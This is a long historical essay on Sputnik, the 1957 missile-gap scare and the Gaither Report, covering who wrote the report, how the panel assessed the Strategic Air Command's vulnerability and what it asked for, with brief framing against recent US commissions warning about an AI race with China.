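# Sputnik, the Gaither Report and American Commissions' Alarms about a Closing Lead, from 1957 to AI

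## What did Sputnik show about Soviet power, and why did it alarm Americans?

Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, went into orbit on 4 October 1957 from a Soviet missile range in Kazakhstan. It carried little more than a radio transmitter, but the rocket that launched it was a version of one built to carry hydrogen bombs to the United States. On 7 November, a panel of private citizens secretly warned President Dwight Eisenhower that Soviet missiles might soon leave the United States open to a disarming attack. Their paper, the Gaither Report, fed the fear of a "missile gap", a supposed Soviet lead in long-range missiles. The fear lasted until 1961, when American intelligence found that no such lead existed.

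Since 2021 American national security commissions have warned in similar terms that China may overtake the United States in artificial intelligence (AI). In 2024 one of them asked Congress for a "Manhattan Project-like" programme, a reference to the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. Historians can check the forecasts of 1957 against what the Soviet Union later built, but it is too early to check the forecasts about AI.

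### Bombers, budgets and an earlier scare

In 1957 the United States relied on bombers to deter a Soviet attack with the threat of retaliation. The Strategic Air Command (SAC) flew them from bases at home and abroad. A bomber needs hours to reach another continent, and radar can detect it on the way, whereas an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) needs only about half an hour. Its engines burn for a few minutes and send a warhead out of the atmosphere, which then falls on a target perhaps 5,500 nautical miles away (about 10,000 kilometres). In 1957 neither side could stop one. An intermediate-range ballistic missile (IRBM) works the same way over some 1,500 nautical miles, enough to reach western Europe and many of SAC's overseas bases from Soviet soil, but not American cities. Bombers destroyed on the ground by missiles cannot retaliate, so a Soviet lead in ICBMs threatened the American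 deterrent as well as American pride.

Eisenhower wanted a deterrent that the economy could sustain for decades, and his administration held defence spending near $38 billion a year. He made such decisions with the National Security Council (NSC), the president's formal body for defence and foreign policy. Its minutes for 7 November record him reminding the meeting that he had asked Congress for $39.5 billion and argued for it on television, and that Congress had cut the figure anyway (National Security Council, 1957). Members of the same Congress were by then complaining about cuts in the missile programme.

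The NSC relied on National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs), the agreed judgements of the American intelligence agencies, for its picture of Soviet forces. Howard Stoertz of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) described how they were produced in a 1968 review, which is included in the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970). A board under the CIA's director drafted each estimate from contributions by all the agencies, with advice from specialists in industry and the universities. Any agency that disagreed could put its dissent in the text.

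American intelligence had already overestimated Soviet forces once. In the mid-1950s officials feared a "bomber gap", a coming Soviet lead in intercontinental bombers, but fewer Soviet bombers appeared than forecast. At the meeting of the National Security Council (1957) on 10 October, six days after Sputnik, Allen Dulles, the Director of Central Intelligence, reported that American intelligence had seen fewer heavy bombers on Soviet airfields than it expected, which raised the question of whether Moscow was losing interest in them. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had just remarked that military aircraft belonged in museums. The bomber shortfall then became evidence in forecasts of Soviet missiles. Stoertz lists the cutback in bombers, "presumably in favor of missiles", among the things that influenced later estimates of the Soviet ICBM force.

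### From the August missile test to the December failure

An early test of the Soviet ICBM, the R-7, failed on 12 July 1957 when the rocket broke up 33 seconds into its flight. On 21 August another R-7 flew the length of the test range to the Kamchatka Peninsula, on the Pacific, where its warhead disintegrated at a height of about ten kilometres, according to RussianSpaceWeb. The Soviet news agency TASS did not mention this in its announcement on 26 August, which the CIA copied into its assessment. TASS claimed a successful test of an intercontinental rocket that had "landed in the target area". Few people in the West paid attention. CIA's *Evaluation of Evidence Concerning Soviet ICBM Flight Tests* (1957), dated 18 September, credited the Soviet Union with two probable ICBM tests, but the analysts' only information on the rockets' range and accuracy came from Soviet statements. The first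 American ICBM, the Atlas, had failed its first test in June.

The Soviet Union then launched Sputnik, which weighed 83.6 kilograms (184 pounds), while the satellite the Americans were preparing weighed 9.8 kilograms (21.5 pounds). According to NASA, Sputnik had passed over the United States twice before Radio Moscow announced it. On 3 November the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 2, whose 508-kilogram (1,118-pound) payload included a dog, Laika.

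The American answer was Vanguard, a navy project. Its managers had promised the world's scientists advance notice of every launch, so the press was watching when they had to postpone the first attempt on 4 December. The next day Secretary of State John Foster Dulles, Allen's brother, complained to the National Security Council (1957) that the delay had made the country "the laughing-stock of the whole Free World". On 6 December the rocket left the pad for about two seconds, then fell back in flames with a test satellite of about three pounds. An army rocket launched the first American satellite, Explorer 1, on 31 January 1958.

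The American delay was partly a choice, though it looked like backwardness. Ryan and Keeley (2017), in *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, an article for the CIA's own journal, show that the government had ample warning. National Intelligence Estimates concluded in December 1955 that the Soviet Union could orbit a simple satellite by 1958, and in March 1957 that it could do so by the end of that year. The administration had meanwhile turned down an army proposal to use an existing rocket, which promised a launch a year before Vanguard. Eisenhower preferred an openly scientific project that would not interfere with military missiles, and he wanted to establish that a satellite may pass over any country, because he hoped to launch reconnaissance satellites later. Several advisers warned him, correctly, that being second would damage American prestige. Nelson Rockefeller, then a special assistant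 at the White House, wrote in May 1955 of "a race that we cannot afford to lose". But because the country had kept its satellite and missile programmes apart, being late with a satellite did not mean it was equally late with missiles, and the public had no way of knowing that.

### What a satellite proves about a missile

Within two days of the launch, American newspapers were presenting the satellite as proof of a Soviet weapon. Wilkinson, in *The Soviet Sputniks and American Fears about the Militarization of Outer Space*, finds this argument in the *Chicago Daily Tribune*, the *Los Angeles Times* and the *Atlanta Constitution*, where an unnamed Vanguard official reasoned that people who could launch a satellite "can drop ICBMs on us". Senator Richard Russell, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, declared that the Russians now had "the ultimate weapon". In December 1957 the intelligence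 agencies completed a special estimate, CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program*, which examined the same inference more carefully and shows which of its steps the evidence supported.

Sputnik was sound evidence of the thrust of Soviet rockets. A satellite stays up because it travels sideways at nearly eight kilometres a second, while a warhead needs a little over seven to cover 10,000 kilometres. A rocket that can put a given weight into orbit can therefore carry a somewhat greater weight between continents, so the mass in orbit indicates the rocket's minimum power. The agencies calculated that the first Sputnik required at least two stages, with engines of 100 and 35 tons of thrust. The same rocket, used as a missile, would carry a 2,000-pound warhead 3,800 to 4,500 nautical miles. The second Sputnik needed either a third stage or a first stage about twice as strong, and the stronger rocket would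 carry the warhead 5,000 to 6,000 nautical miles.

The difference mattered because a missile with a range of 3,800 nautical miles could reach the most distant important American targets only from the Chukotsk Peninsula, the exposed tip of Siberia that faces Alaska. Most of the agencies settled on the larger rocket, though they conceded that they had no evidence of its engines. The army's intelligence chief dissented in favour of the smaller one. All of them underestimated the R-7, which lifted off with more than 400 tons of thrust, about double the larger estimate. The people most impressed by Sputnik were closer to the truth about the power of Soviet rockets.

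The agencies refused to infer good ICBM guidance from the satellites, because launching a satellite requires less precision than hitting a target. They supposed that the Soviet military wanted a missile with a "circular error probable" of five nautical miles or less, meaning that half the warheads would fall within that distance of the target. If the engines shut down with the rocket going one metre per second too fast, the highest point of an orbit like Sputnik's rises by about four kilometres, which makes little difference to a satellite. The same error makes a warhead on a 10,000-kilometre flight overshoot by about six kilometres, which uses up most of the permitted error. The agencies still expected good ICBM guidance soon, based on at least 300 firings of shorter-range Soviet missiles that they had tracked since 1953. They judged that the kind of guidance those missiles probably used,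 if Soviet engineers improved it somewhat, could meet the five-mile standard in an ICBM in 1958.

Neither Sputnik launch tested whether a Soviet warhead could survive the heat of re-entering the atmosphere at several kilometres a second, because a satellite does not have to return to Earth. The agencies admitted they did not know what kind of nose cone Soviet engineers were developing. They assumed from American experience that re-entry would not delay the programme, and did not know that the warhead launched on 21 August had broken up over Kamchatka. In his television speech of 7 November, Eisenhower described re-entry as one of the hard obstacles to a useful weapon and displayed beside his desk an army Jupiter missile's nose cone that had been to space and back, as Time reported.

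A satellite launch also does not show whether a weapon is ready for use or how many exist. The agencies thought that an ICBM would need 20 to 50 test flights before half of the missiles fired could be expected to work. They had seen four launches from the new range, two of which had carried the Sputniks. The Joint Staff's intelligence deputy doubted that the other two had been missile tests and believed that the real test programme had not started. The agencies had no direct evidence about production, but they still estimated that trained Soviet troops would have ten prototype missiles at some time between mid-1958 and mid-1959, 100 missiles about a year after that, and 500 within two or at most three years of the first ten.

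The analysts chose the figure of 500 arbitrarily, by their own account, rather than from anything seen in the Soviet Union. They then asked whether the Soviet economy could manage it. They costed missiles on trains at $2.5 billion and missiles in hardened underground sites at $3.5 billion, allowed for production, crews and construction, and concluded that it could. This kind of capability estimate describes what a rival could build if it tried hard, which may be very far from what it will build, as it was in this case. Sputnik's influence is clearest in the timetable. CIA's *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles* (1957), a briefing note of 11 December, records that the agencies had just moved up the expected date of the first Soviet capability from 1960–61 to 1958–59.

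Eisenhower had drawn most of these distinctions in public within a week of the first launch. In *The President's News Conference* (1957) for 9 October, he separated the satellite from the missile and pointed out that a "target area" can be any size. He granted that the Soviet rockets had "very powerful thrust" and that this was important, as Time's *The Race to Come* reported, but he saw little immediate military significance in it. His deputy secretary of defence, Donald Quarles, told the NSC the next day that Soviet competence in long-range rockets was "even more advanced" than the government had believed. The two statements are compatible, but much of Eisenhower's confidence rested on secret intelligence that he could not quote, and without it he sounded complacent.

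### Who was alarmed

The usual account is that Sputnik shocked the whole nation. Dickson, in *A Blow to the Nation*, opens with the historian Daniel Boorstin's judgement that no object so small and harmless had ever "created such consternation". Eisenhower came to believe something similar. At the NSC on 7 November, he mentioned information, received that day, that fear had pervaded the population. According to a NASA summary, the US Information Agency, the government's publicity service abroad, had concluded three weeks earlier that near-hysteria in the United States was making friendly countries more worried.

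The polls show a milder reaction. Donald Michael, a social psychologist, reviewed them at a Washington seminar a year later, and his figures appear in *American Reactions to Crisis* (International Affairs Seminars of Washington, 1958). The Opinion Research Corporation found 13 per cent of its sample convinced that the country had fallen dangerously behind. Another 36 per cent thought it was behind but would catch up, and 46 per cent thought it was at least level. In Gallup's poll of Washington and Chicago, half the respondents saw the satellite as a blow to American prestige, and 60 per cent expected the next great advance to be American. In Minnesota, 65 per cent told the *Minneapolis Star and Tribune* that the United States could put up a satellite within 30 days of the Soviet success, but it took nearly four months.

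Part of this calm came from ignorance. Six months before Sputnik, half of the American public had never heard of an earth satellite. In Baltimore 60 per cent had heard of one, but only about 17 per cent had a realistic idea of what it was, and those figures hardly changed after the launch, even though newspapers had explained satellites at length. When asked how the Russians had managed it, 54 per cent of the Baltimore sample had no idea and 25 per cent said that the Russians tried harder. People who did not know what a satellite was could hardly have considered the missile that it implied. The seminar record gives no sample sizes. Almost half of the Opinion Research sample thought the United States was behind, so their answers suggest concern, but they do not show panic. Michael concluded that "if there was any trauma" it had occurred in Washington.

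His explanation was that officials had read the newspapers and mistaken the alarm of the press and politicians for the public's, and that what the government then said and did confused matters further. Wilkinson, working from newspapers and magazines rather than polls, agrees that the media in many ways created the crisis, though he finds readers who wrote in to defend the president, and he does not think prominent people were faking their fear. When the budget director, Percival Brundage, predicted that everyone would have forgotten Sputnik in six months, Perle Mesta, a former American minister to Luxembourg, answered that "in six months we may all be dead". Eisenhower's popularity reached the lowest point of his presidency in April 1958, but the country was also in a recession by then, so the drop does not settle whether Sputnik had alarmed the public.

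Many of those who raised the alarm had a cause of their own, which Michael called axe-grinding. Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic leader in the Senate, began planning an inquiry into the missile and satellite programmes on the night of 4 October, according to an aide's account in American Spacecraft's *One Small Ball in the Air*, the text of a NASA history. The issue could help both his party and his career. J. Sterling Livingston of Harvard told a closed briefing for business leaders on 21 November that the B-52 bomber had taken eight years from conception to production, while its Soviet counterpart had taken four or five. The briefing was published in Livingston and Foster (1958), *Soviet Progress vs. American Enterprise*. He wanted faster decisions, a civilian agency for radically new weapons and better profits for contractors. His complaint about slowness may well have been fair, since a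 Pentagon study group had found that the military took five years on average just to decide whether to go ahead with a new air weapon. But he could have made much the same case in September, before Sputnik.

### What Washington did, and the parts of an alarm

Eisenhower at first wanted to change nothing. On 10 October he told the National Security Council that officials should answer questions by saying that the country had a good satellite plan and would stick to it. Arthur Larson, who ran the US Information Agency, wondered whether that was enough and suggested aiming for the next breakthrough, perhaps a manned satellite or a flight to the moon. The president replied that the United States could not try to beat the Russians in every branch of research.

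Eisenhower began to yield within weeks. In November he appointed James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as his science adviser. Time's *Turnabout* reported that Senator Styles Bridges, after meeting Eisenhower, said defence might cost $2 billion more than the planned $38 billion. Johnson's hearings before the Senate's Preparedness Subcommittee opened on 25 November. In February 1958 the Defense Department set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA) to run space and other novel projects outside the rival armed services. Eisenhower signed the act creating NASA on 29 July, and the agency opened on 1 October with about 8,000 employees and a $100 million annual budget inherited from an older aeronautics committee. The National Defense Education Act of September 1958 set aside about $1 billion over four years for student loans and the teaching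 of science, mathematics and languages. Congress also gave the National Science Foundation, which pays for basic research, $134 million for 1959, almost $100 million more than the year before.

Very little of this had to do with the military question of whether SAC's bombers would survive a missile attack. General Thomas Power, the head of SAC, was one of those who voiced that worry. He told an air force audience that autumn that the Soviet Union would strike as soon as it had enough missiles, which observers expected in late 1960.

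Power's warning follows the pattern of most alarms over a closing lead, which have five parts. The first is an estimate of the rival's strength, here based on the rocket that Sputnik had revealed. The second is a projection from that estimate, as when the intelligence agencies went from ten prototypes to 500 missiles. The third is a date when the danger begins. Strategists later called the period that follows a window of vulnerability, in which the rival is expected to hold a temporary and dangerous advantage. The fourth is the cost of responding, and the fifth is a call for haste, often for a crash programme, a state-backed effort that puts speed ahead of cost and ordinary procedure. An alarm can be right in one part and wrong in another. In December 1957 the agencies underestimated the power of the Soviet rocket and greatly overestimated how many missiles would follow. By then the Gaither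 panel had already given Eisenhower an alarm with all five parts.

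## Who wrote the Gaither Report, and what had they been asked?

The NSC ordered the Gaither study on 4 April 1957, exactly six months before Sputnik, and the panel began to form in May. In August, according to Halperin's *The Gaither Committee and the Policy Process* (1961), the columnist Stewart Alsop reported that Eisenhower had asked Gaither to study new technical defences against atomic attack. Alsop wondered whether anything solid would come of it "in the present national mood of complacency". Because the report reached Eisenhower a month after Sputnik, it is easily mistaken for a response to the satellite. Weapons and Warfare's *Gaither Report*, an entry on a military history website, wrongly says that Eisenhower commissioned the study after the launch.

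The study began in December 1956, when Val Peterson, the head of the Federal Civil Defense Administration, proposed a national shelter programme to the government. The NSC responded by ordering four studies, which Haskins (1957) listed in a briefing note for the council, *A Federal Shelter Program for Civil Defense*. A committee from several agencies compared up to five shelter programmes by cost and the share of the population they would protect. The Council of Economic Advisers examined the effects on the economy, and the Treasury considered grants, loans and tax incentives for building shelters. The remaining study went to the Science Advisory Committee, a group of scientists attached to the Office of Defense Mobilization. It was to weigh passive defences, such as shelters, against active ones that try to stop the attacker, such as anti-aircraft missiles. The committee set up the Security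 Resources Panel to do this. The panel took its popular name from its first director, H. Rowan Gaither, the head of the Ford Foundation.

### How a question about shelters became a question about bombers

The panel set out its instructions at the start of its report, under the heading "Assignment". Congress printed the text in the Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1976), after the government declassified the report. The panel had to form a "broad-brush opinion" on which active and passive measures would best protect civilians for their cost. It said it had also been asked to study the deterrent value of American retaliatory forces and the economic and political consequences of any large shift in defence programmes, but it did not say who had asked.

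In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Robert Sprague, 1986*, Sprague, who took over from Gaither as director, traced the panel's wider scope to Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at RAND, a research organisation founded to assist the air force. Wohlstetter's team had recently completed R-290, a study of how to protect SAC from attack. Gaither also chaired RAND's board, and when Wohlstetter heard in May that Gaither would direct the panel, he briefed him and the other trustees on the findings and urged a broader assignment. "All of us bought this suggestion," Sprague said. Wohlstetter described his recommendations to the panel in an interview for the same television series, Digital Commonwealth's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Albert Wohlstetter, 1986*.

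Wohlstetter's argument followed from the question the NSC had asked, because a panel comparing ways to save lives had to consider both the chance of a nuclear attack and the number of people it would kill. Expected deaths are the product of the two. Shelters mainly reduce the number killed. If SAC could survive a surprise attack and retaliate, the Soviet Union would be less likely to attack at all, and civilians would be safer than in any shelter.

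Engineers can test how much radiation a shelter keeps out, but nobody can measure how many lives a safer bomber force saves, because that depends on how inclined Soviet leaders are to attack. The panel dealt with their intentions in one sentence, saying it had found nothing in Soviet policy since 1945 "to refute the conclusion that USSR intentions are expansionist". It therefore went on to compare American and Soviet military and economic capabilities. But a government can want to expand without being willing to risk a nuclear war.

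Sprague's memory was not exact, since he recalled Wohlstetter asking for a study of both active and passive defences, which the April order already covered. The new element was the retaliatory force. *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of Paul Nitze, credits the wider scope "in good part" to Nitze, a former State Department official on the panel's staff. Wohlstetter and Nitze may both have pushed for it, but only Sprague's account explains how the idea reached the panel's leaders at the start.

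The Weapons and Warfare entry also accuses the members of going far beyond their mission. They did enlarge it, but openly. When the panel's leaders met Eisenhower on 4 November, Gaither told him that they had concentrated "primarily on the deterrent", according to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957). Eisenhower raised no objection. He thought SAC was stronger than the group had suggested, partly because it could disperse to bases overseas. But he too was inclined to spend defence money on the security of the striking forces, and he ranked shelters rather low.

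### Ninety people and other people's studies

Gaither organised the study but fell ill in September, and later returned as an adviser. Sprague, the chairman of an electrical company in Massachusetts, replaced him, with William Foster, an executive at the Olin-Mathieson chemical company, as co-director. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the report lists the other members of the steering committee they led. Jerome Wiesner of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Hector Skifter of Airborne Instruments Laboratories ran the group on active defence. William Webster, who managed an electricity company, and James Perkins of the Carnegie Corporation, a charitable foundation, ran the group on passive defence. The president of the Brookings Institution and a McKinsey consultant handled economic and political questions, and a Bell Laboratories scientist handled the calculations. The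 president of Williams College was also a member.

A separate advisory panel, which supplied prestige, included Robert Lovett, a former secretary of defence; John McCloy, the chairman of the Chase Manhattan Bank; Frank Stanton, the president of CBS; and the physicist Ernest Lawrence. Eisenhower told the group on 4 November that its conclusions encouraged him because he knew how much influence its members had.

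More than ninety people took part, including advisers and staff. The steering committee wrote in its covering letter, which the Joint Committee on Defense Production also printed, that it had decided early on to examine existing studies by large, experienced groups inside and outside the armed forces and relate them to the panel's question, rather than "try for invention". The working groups spent considerable time with the people behind those studies, asking about their assumptions and the methods of the more important war games. They could also question officials at the Defense Department, the CIA, the Treasury and other agencies.

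This was a sensible way to cover so much ground in six months, but it made the panel less independent than its size suggests. If the earlier studies shared a mistaken assumption, ninety readers might well repeat it. Some members had helped to produce the earlier work. Wiesner, for instance, had brought Nitze into a study of continental air defence in 1955. Only a few members could see the best evidence. The steering committee wrote that "special members" had seen particularly sensitive studies and intelligence, which had influenced the final judgements, but it did not name the members or describe the material. McCloy told the National Security Council on 7 November that he had not visited SAC's headquarters and had to take others' word that the force was vulnerable.

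Nitze did not sign the report, but there is good evidence that he helped draft it. The roster lists him among 67 "project members", under the School of Advanced International Studies in Washington, which he had helped to found. Sprague remembered him as a knowledgeable and important member of the staff who attended many of the steering committee's morning meetings. The National Security Archive, a research organisation that publishes declassified documents, also refers to his role in drafting the report. This does not make him its sole author, and the steering committee accepted full responsibility for the text.

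Nitze, who helped write the report on Eisenhower's defence programme, was one of the president's political opponents and had made a similar case before. In 1950 he led the drafting of NSC-68, a secret paper calling for a large military build-up. Under Eisenhower he persistently criticised the limits on defence spending, and around 1957 he was also vice-chairman of the Democratic Party's advisory committee on foreign and defence policy.

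### What Sprague found at SAC

The panel's most important original research was a visit to SAC's headquarters in Omaha. The whole steering committee and several others went the first time, and Sprague recalled that General Curtis LeMay treated them as if he were addressing the Chamber of Commerce. They complained to Robert Cutler, the president's national security assistant, who arranged a second visit for Sprague, Foster, Wiesner and Webster. Sprague dated the second visit to about 16 September, almost three weeks before Sputnik.

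LeMay had a large map of SAC's thirty or so bases in the United States, marked with the number and type of bombers at each base and the time they had needed to take off in a recent exercise. Sprague compared those times with the warning American radars would give of approaching Soviet bombers. He concluded that the attack would destroy every aircraft before it could take off.

LeMay was unconcerned. He took Sprague to a room where messages were arriving from aircraft flying around, and sometimes over, the Soviet Union. He said that if the messages showed Soviet bombers massing for an attack, he would destroy the bombers before they took off. Sprague objected that this was not national policy. By Sprague's account, LeMay replied, "No it's not national policy, but it's my policy." Sprague found the answer reassuring and did not report it when he returned to Washington. Wiesner remembered a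 milder remark, that LeMay's job was to make it possible for the president to change his mind, but Sprague said he had been alone with LeMay. According to the summary of GBH's *Interview with Jerome Wiesner, 1986*, Wiesner also described discovering that the air force maintained a first-strike capability despite official policy.

Sprague and LeMay relied on different kinds of warning. Sprague assumed only tactical warning, which comes when radar detects bombers already on their way. LeMay counted on strategic warning, meaning signs of preparation before the bombers leave, and on using it to strike first. A country whose policy was to retaliate could not depend on striking first. If the signs did not appear, or the president refused to act on them, SAC would have only the time between radar detection and the bombers' arrival.

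The air force's civilian head, James Douglas, disputed the finding over lunch on 6 November, saying that at least 168 bombers would survive a surprise attack. Sprague answered that the number of surviving aircraft was the wrong measure, because bombers that escaped to civilian airfields would have skeleton crews and too little fuel to reach the Soviet Union. The attack would also destroy their weapons, left behind at the SAC bases. LeMay, who was at the table, said Sprague was correct. This is the strongest support for the finding, because LeMay had strong reason to defend the force he had built.

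The official record is less dramatic than Sprague's memory. According to the National Security Council minutes, he told Eisenhower in a private meeting on 7 November that a "relatively small number" of bombers could have taken off in time on a recent date when SAC was not on alert, and that SAC had improved since then. In 1986 he recalled that nobody had asked a question, but the minutes show him answering one from Secretary Dulles. He also called the Omaha base LeMay's headquarters, although General Power headed SAC by that autumn.

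Neither slip affects the take-off times, which both the minutes and LeMay's answer at lunch support. But those times could not show that the Soviet Union could exploit the weakness. Sprague himself thought Soviet bombers might have to fly one-way missions, and American intelligence had by then seen fewer of these bombers than it expected.

### Did the members' interests shape the result?

McCloy himself told Eisenhower on 4 November that the rivalry between the armed services was spreading to industry and the universities, which were forming ties to particular services. There were examples on the panel's own roster. Nine of the 67 project members worked for the military contractors Boeing, Lockheed, Hughes, Raytheon, Philco, AVCO or Ramo-Wooldridge, and another came from SAC. Bell Laboratories, which had helped to develop the army's Nike anti-aircraft missiles, had five people on the full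 roster, and the panel favoured adapting either the Nike-Hercules or a rival missile, Talos, to defend SAC's bases.

But the recommendations do not closely match the contractors' interests. The panel wanted many more Atlas and Titan missiles, but Convair and Martin, which built them, had nobody on the panel. More than half of the money it proposed was for protecting civilians, largely with fallout shelters, which offered little business to an aircraft company.

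RAND's influence is easier to establish. Halperin found that Wohlstetter's study heavily influenced the panel's proposals on SAC, and that its analysis of civil defence reflected the ideas of Herman Kahn, another RAND strategist. The panel's technical adviser and two project members also came from RAND. Gaither was directing a review that relied on the work of an organisation whose board he chaired. But Wohlstetter was giving the air force, RAND's main client, an unwelcome warning that its bombers might never leave the ground. The air force could still benefit from the panel's proposals, since protecting SAC would cost money and the panel also wanted more missiles.

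Lovett defended the members at the NSC on 7 November, saying that the conclusions had been forced on them "against their own liking and inclination". His claim deserves some weight, but people who ask for money often present themselves as reluctant, and Lovett admitted that he had no authority to speak for the other advisers. There is better evidence that some individuals were reluctant. Gaither told Eisenhower that the group had at first doubted the value of fallout shelters, McCloy still had reservations about them, and Halperin names Sprague among those reluctant to endorse spending programmes of any kind.

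Lovett's description does not fit Nitze. In January 1954 he had circulated a memo warning that 1958 and 1960 would be especially dangerous years unless the administration acted. In 1957 the panel expected the Soviet threat to become critical in 1959 or early 1960. The similar dates may be a coincidence, since by then intelligence on Soviet missiles was beginning to point to the same period, but Nitze had settled on his dates before that intelligence existed.

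Snead (1997) concluded in *Eisenhower and the Gaither Report*, a doctoral dissertation on the panel, that its members' preconceptions shaped the findings as much as the evidence did. This criticism is more convincing than the one about contracts, though it applies to some findings more than others. The panel had figures on SAC's reaction time from SAC's own exercise, but it had far less evidence about what Soviet leaders intended and how many missiles they would build, so its members' assumptions counted for more on those questions.

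## What did the Gaither Report claim, and what did it ask for?

The Gaither Report, fourteen pages long plus appendices, argued that the Soviet Union already matched American spending on the armed forces and heavy industry, despite having a much smaller economy. It also warned that from 1959 Soviet missiles might be able to destroy the Strategic Air Command before its bombers left the ground. It asked Eisenhower for about $44 billion over five years, on top of a defence budget of $38 billion a year.

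### A smaller economy and an equal effort

The Security Resources Panel (1957), the Gaither panel's official name, began by comparing Soviet and American gross national product (GNP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year. It put Soviet GNP at "more than one-third" of America's and growing one and a half times as fast. Even if Soviet growth halved by 1980, the panel wrote, Soviet output would by then be more than half of America's.

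That last claim does not follow from the others. In an appendix, the panel assumed that the American economy would grow by 3.5 per cent a year, so "half again as fast" means 5.25 per cent. If Soviet growth slowed steadily from 5.25 per cent in 1957 to 2.625 per cent in 1980, it would drop below the American rate in about 1972. By then the Soviet economy would have risen from a third of the size of the American one to about 38 per cent, and by 1980 it would have slipped back to 37 per cent. To pass half by 1980, it would have had to start at 45 per cent of American output, or with growth of about 7 per cent a year, twice the American rate. The panel's figure fits constant Soviet growth of 5.25 per cent, since one third multiplied by (1.0525 ÷ 1.035)²³ is 0.49. The panel did not show its calculations, so it may have assumed other growth rates.

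The mistake barely weakens the military argument, which depended more on how Moscow divided its output than on its size. The panel put Soviet spending in 1957 at $40 billion for the armed forces and $17 billion for investment in heavy industry, in 1955 prices. The total of $57 billion roughly equalled American spending on the same two things, but it took about two fifths of Soviet output. The United States spent 8.5 per cent of its output on defence. A chart of production in 1956 showed the same priorities in goods. The Soviet Union made twice as many machine tools as the United States and half as much steel, but only one car for every 58 American ones.

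The panel then projected that Soviet military spending "may be double ours" in a decade if it kept growing as it had in the 1950s and American spending stayed constant. Soviet spending would have to rise from $40 billion to about $76 billion, or 6.6 per cent a year, which is faster than the 5.25 per cent growth implied for the Soviet economy. That was possible for a government willing to hold down living standards. But half of the result comes from holding American spending constant. If American defence kept its 8.5 per cent share of a growing economy, it would reach about $54 billion in ten years, and Soviet spending would be some 40 per cent higher instead of double. The projection was a reasonable criticism of Eisenhower's wish to hold the budget near $38 billion, but as a forecast of the two countries' strength it assumed that the United States would not respond to Soviet growth for ten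 years.

### Four periods

The panel set out the military danger in a timetable that divided the future into four periods. The panel assumed that the United States would keep to its existing programmes and that the Soviet Union would build what the panel expected.

The panel judged that in the present period, lasting until 1959 or early 1960, either side could almost completely disarm the other's bombers in a surprise attack if it came at a quiet time, when those bombers were not on alert. The United States could also make a "decisive" attack, meaning one that essentially ended the enemy's ability to strike back, reduced its civil, political or cultural life to chaos, or both. The panel thought the Soviet Union could make only a "destructive" attack. It also noted that Soviet factories had produced few long-range jet bombers in recent months, and concluded that Moscow was probably taking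 a calculated risk while it shifted its effort from bombers to missiles.

The critical period would then run until 1961 or 1962. The Soviet Union would probably have a "significant" force of ICBMs by 1959, with warheads in the megaton range (equal to a million tons of TNT or more), and the United States probably would not. SAC would have no radar able to detect missiles and no bases hardened to withstand a nuclear blast. The panel feared that missiles would arrive without warning and destroy the American bombers and their stock of weapons, and that Soviet bombers would follow some hours later, when the United States had little left to retaliate with.

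The panel did not say how many missiles the first stage required, or how many it expected the Soviet Union to have. The standards that the intelligence agencies used that December allow a rough estimate. If half of the missiles work and half of those land within five nautical miles of the target, and if a warhead landing that close destroys every bomber on the base, which is generous to the attacker, each missile has one chance in four of success. Eight missiles would then give a 90 per cent chance of destroying one base, and SAC's thirty or so American bases would require about 240. The agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would have that many in 1960 or 1961, which is later than the panel's date of 1959 for a vulnerable SAC but still within the period it called critical. The alarm therefore depended on a forecast of rapid missile production, which turned out to be badly wrong.

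For the third period, which would last until sometime between 1970 and 1975, the panel assumed that the United States would have hardened its missile bases, built reliable warning radar and put a large part of SAC on constant alert. Both countries would have many more ICBMs. An attack by either could be decisive unless the victim had fallout shelters, but hardened bases would allow the victim to retaliate just as destructively.

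In the timetable's final period, more accurate missiles with larger warheads could kill nearly everyone in the cities, even people in blast shelters. The panel expected an "extremely unstable equilibrium", in which a temporary advance, such as a dependable defence against missiles, might bring one country close to being able to annihilate the other. In its foreword to the 1976 reprint, the Joint Committee on Defense Production rightly credited the panel with overturning the assumption that the nuclear balance was stable by nature. The committee also criticised the panel for recommending things that could make the balance less stable. The timetable supports this criticism, because it named missile defence as the kind of advance that might upset the balance, and the panel wanted a missile defence for American cities.

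### What a closing window could justify

In the report's timetable, the United States would hold an advantage until 1959 or early 1960, and the Soviet Union would then hold one for two or three years. The panel concluded that the country should hurry, because the next two years were critical and the risk of failing to act at once was "unacceptable". It also concluded that the country should consider negotiating early. The best time to bargain might be as soon as SAC had an effective alert and could make a decisive attack even after being surprised, since the American position "might never be as strong again".

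The same timetable could also be used to argue for preventive war, since a government that believes it can win a war now, and that its enemy will be able to win one in two years, has a reason to fight now. The panel did not recommend this, and its argument contains two reasons against it. It thought the United States could close the Soviet window of advantage with more spending. It also thought a Soviet attack on the United States would already be very destructive, so an American strike that missed some of the Soviet bombers could lead to millions of American deaths. These reasons would not have persuaded a reader who believed that Congress would never provide the money, or that war was coming anyway.

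A Soviet planner who believed the timetable would also have some reason to attack before the Americans hardened their bases and his advantage disappeared. Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, made this argument about shelters at a meeting of the National Security Council (1958) on 16 January. He said that if finished shelters would deter an attack, the Russians might be moved to strike before the Americans finished them. The same objection applies to any protection that takes years to build and cannot be hidden, so it is strongest against the shelter programme, which would take about five years, and weakest against an alert, which SAC could introduce quickly.

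Ten days earlier the National Security Council had discussed whether to publish the report. Most of the recommendations had by then appeared in the *Washington Post*, and Vice President Richard Nixon told the council that releasing them would do no particular harm. But he thought releasing the timetable would be dangerous because of its effect on allies and other nations. The full text stayed secret until January 1973. According to a *New York Times* article in the CIA's files, the council had refused the newspaper's request for it, and a review committee chaired by President Eisenhower's son John overruled the council on appeal.

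### What to do first

The panel ranked its proposals by value for money. It put protecting and strengthening the retaliatory forces first, because preventing a war would protect civilians better than anything else.

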